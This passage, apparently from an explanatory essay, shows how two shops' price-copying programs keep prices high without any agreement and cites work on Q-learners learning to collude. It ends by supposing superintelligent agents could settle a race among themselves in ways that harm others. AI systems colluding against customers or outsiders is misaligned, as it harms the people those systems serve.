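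Suppose both shops now use programs that copy the other's last price. A shop that switches permanently to the low price earns 600 on the first day but only 300 a day after that, when it could have earned 500 every day. So both keep their prices high, without making an agreement or exchanging messages. A program that checks prices every minute can respond almost at once, which leaves even less to gain from undercutting.

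The programs don't need to be very intelligent, or even to start with this strategy. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that Q-learners can learn to collude when they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against themselves. A Q-learner is a simple program that learns by trial and error how much each action tends to earn. The proof covers two players with two options each, so it doesn't follow that a thousand agents with many options would learn to collude. Repetition also wouldn't help Fearon's two gunslingers, since one of them may not survive the first round.

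The shops have escaped their dilemma, but their customers now pay more. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can harm everyone outside the group. Superintelligent agents could do the same on a larger scale, by ending a damaging race among themselves in a way that harms others.
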